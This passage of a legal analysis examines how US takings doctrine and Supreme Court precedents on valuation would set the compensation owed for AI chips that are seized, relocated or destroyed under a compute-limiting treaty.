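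Trade secrets could easily be worth more than that access. For any training run above 10²² operations, the MIRI draft requires a report with all the training code and data. The draft limits copying and disclosure, and the company would have a takings claim only if its secrets lost value despite those limits. Customers' data raises a different problem. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines Fourth and First Amendment objections to oversight that requires access to users' encrypted data or makes companies build ways to decrypt it. A successful objection would stop that part of the monitoring, no matter how much the government offered to pay.

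In the relocation version, officials move the servers to a government-approved facility and the company uses them over a network. The company would keep its title and perhaps most of its income, but the government would physically control the machines. *Horne* suggests that an owner's remaining interest in the property does not prevent a taking. That interest might still greatly reduce the award. If a buyer would pay $31.5 million for the servers in the company's own building and $27 million for the same servers with remote access only, the company's loss would be $4.5 million.

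*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) shows how small such an award can be. In 1943 the government took control of a coal mine to prevent a strike but left the managers to run it. The Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking. The owner received $2,241.26, the part of its operating losses that government control had caused.

Destruction would cost the company the full $31.5 million, but it would also give the government its best chance of paying nothing. Besides the danger argument that succeeded in *Caltex*, the government could cite the many kinds of takings claims that courts reject outright. *Per Se Non-Takings*, in the Texas Law Review, finds that courts have used firm rules to refuse compensation surprisingly often, although commentators usually associate such rules with victories for owners. The government might also argue from the wording of the Takings Clause that nobody uses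 a shredded processor. *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* argues that judges should pay more attention to those words when they decide whether the government has to pay. The company would reply that the public had used the destruction itself to obtain the other countries' compliance, which was the whole purpose of the treaty.

Destruction is also the version in which an injunction would matter most. Officials could return servers they had wrongly moved, but the treaty might prevent the company from replacing destroyed ones by forbidding anyone to sell it more. A judge unsure about the government's authority would therefore have a good reason to allow removal but forbid destruction until the case was over.

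### When the treaty lowers the price

The treaty might have made the chips much cheaper by the day the government took them. Whether the company would bear that loss depends on what caused the price to fall.

A ban on large training runs would lower demand for all H100s, including those the government never took. Courts normally let the government pay a price that general regulation has reduced. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that wanted 22 cents a pound, when the legal maximum under wartime price controls was 6.63 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the company was owed only the controlled price, although it had bought the pepper earlier and had hoped to sell it after the controls ended.

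The expectation of seizure would also lower the price, since nobody would pay $246,000 for a server that officials were about to collect. But the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that the government may not depress the value of property by threatening to take it and then benefit from the lower price. A court would therefore try to estimate what the chips would have sold for if buyers had known about the training ban but not about the coming collection.

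Suppose the price of a used H100 fell from $30,750 to $18,000 before the government took the cluster, and the judge found that the training ban had caused $8,000 of the fall and fear of seizure had caused the other $4,750. The company would recover $22,750 a chip, or about $23.3 million in total. That is $8.2 million less than the cluster was worth before the treaty but $4.9 million more than its market price when the government took it.

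The company would argue that this division is artificial because the training ban and the collection of chips belong to a single treaty. It would ask the judge to ignore the whole fall and award $31.5 million. The argument has some force because the price controls on pepper applied to the entire trade and were not imposed to help the army requisition it. *Turney*, where the government had closed the market for the radar, also supports the company. But the training ban would serve a purpose even if the government collected no chips, so judges would probably treat at least part of the loss as an ordinary effect of regulation.

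The MIRI draft would let owners keep sets of up to sixteen H100s outside the monitored facilities. The price of those chips might provide evidence for the division, because it would roughly reflect the effect of the training ban alone. The comparison would be imperfect, because the draft also requires the inspectorate to authorize any sale and halts production at factories that inspectors cannot monitor.

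A halt in production could even raise the price of existing chips if demand for running older models stayed strong. The company's compensation would probably include an increase caused by a general shortage, but it would not include one caused by the government's own purchases. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court excluded the part of a tugboat's price that the government's wartime demand for tugs had created.
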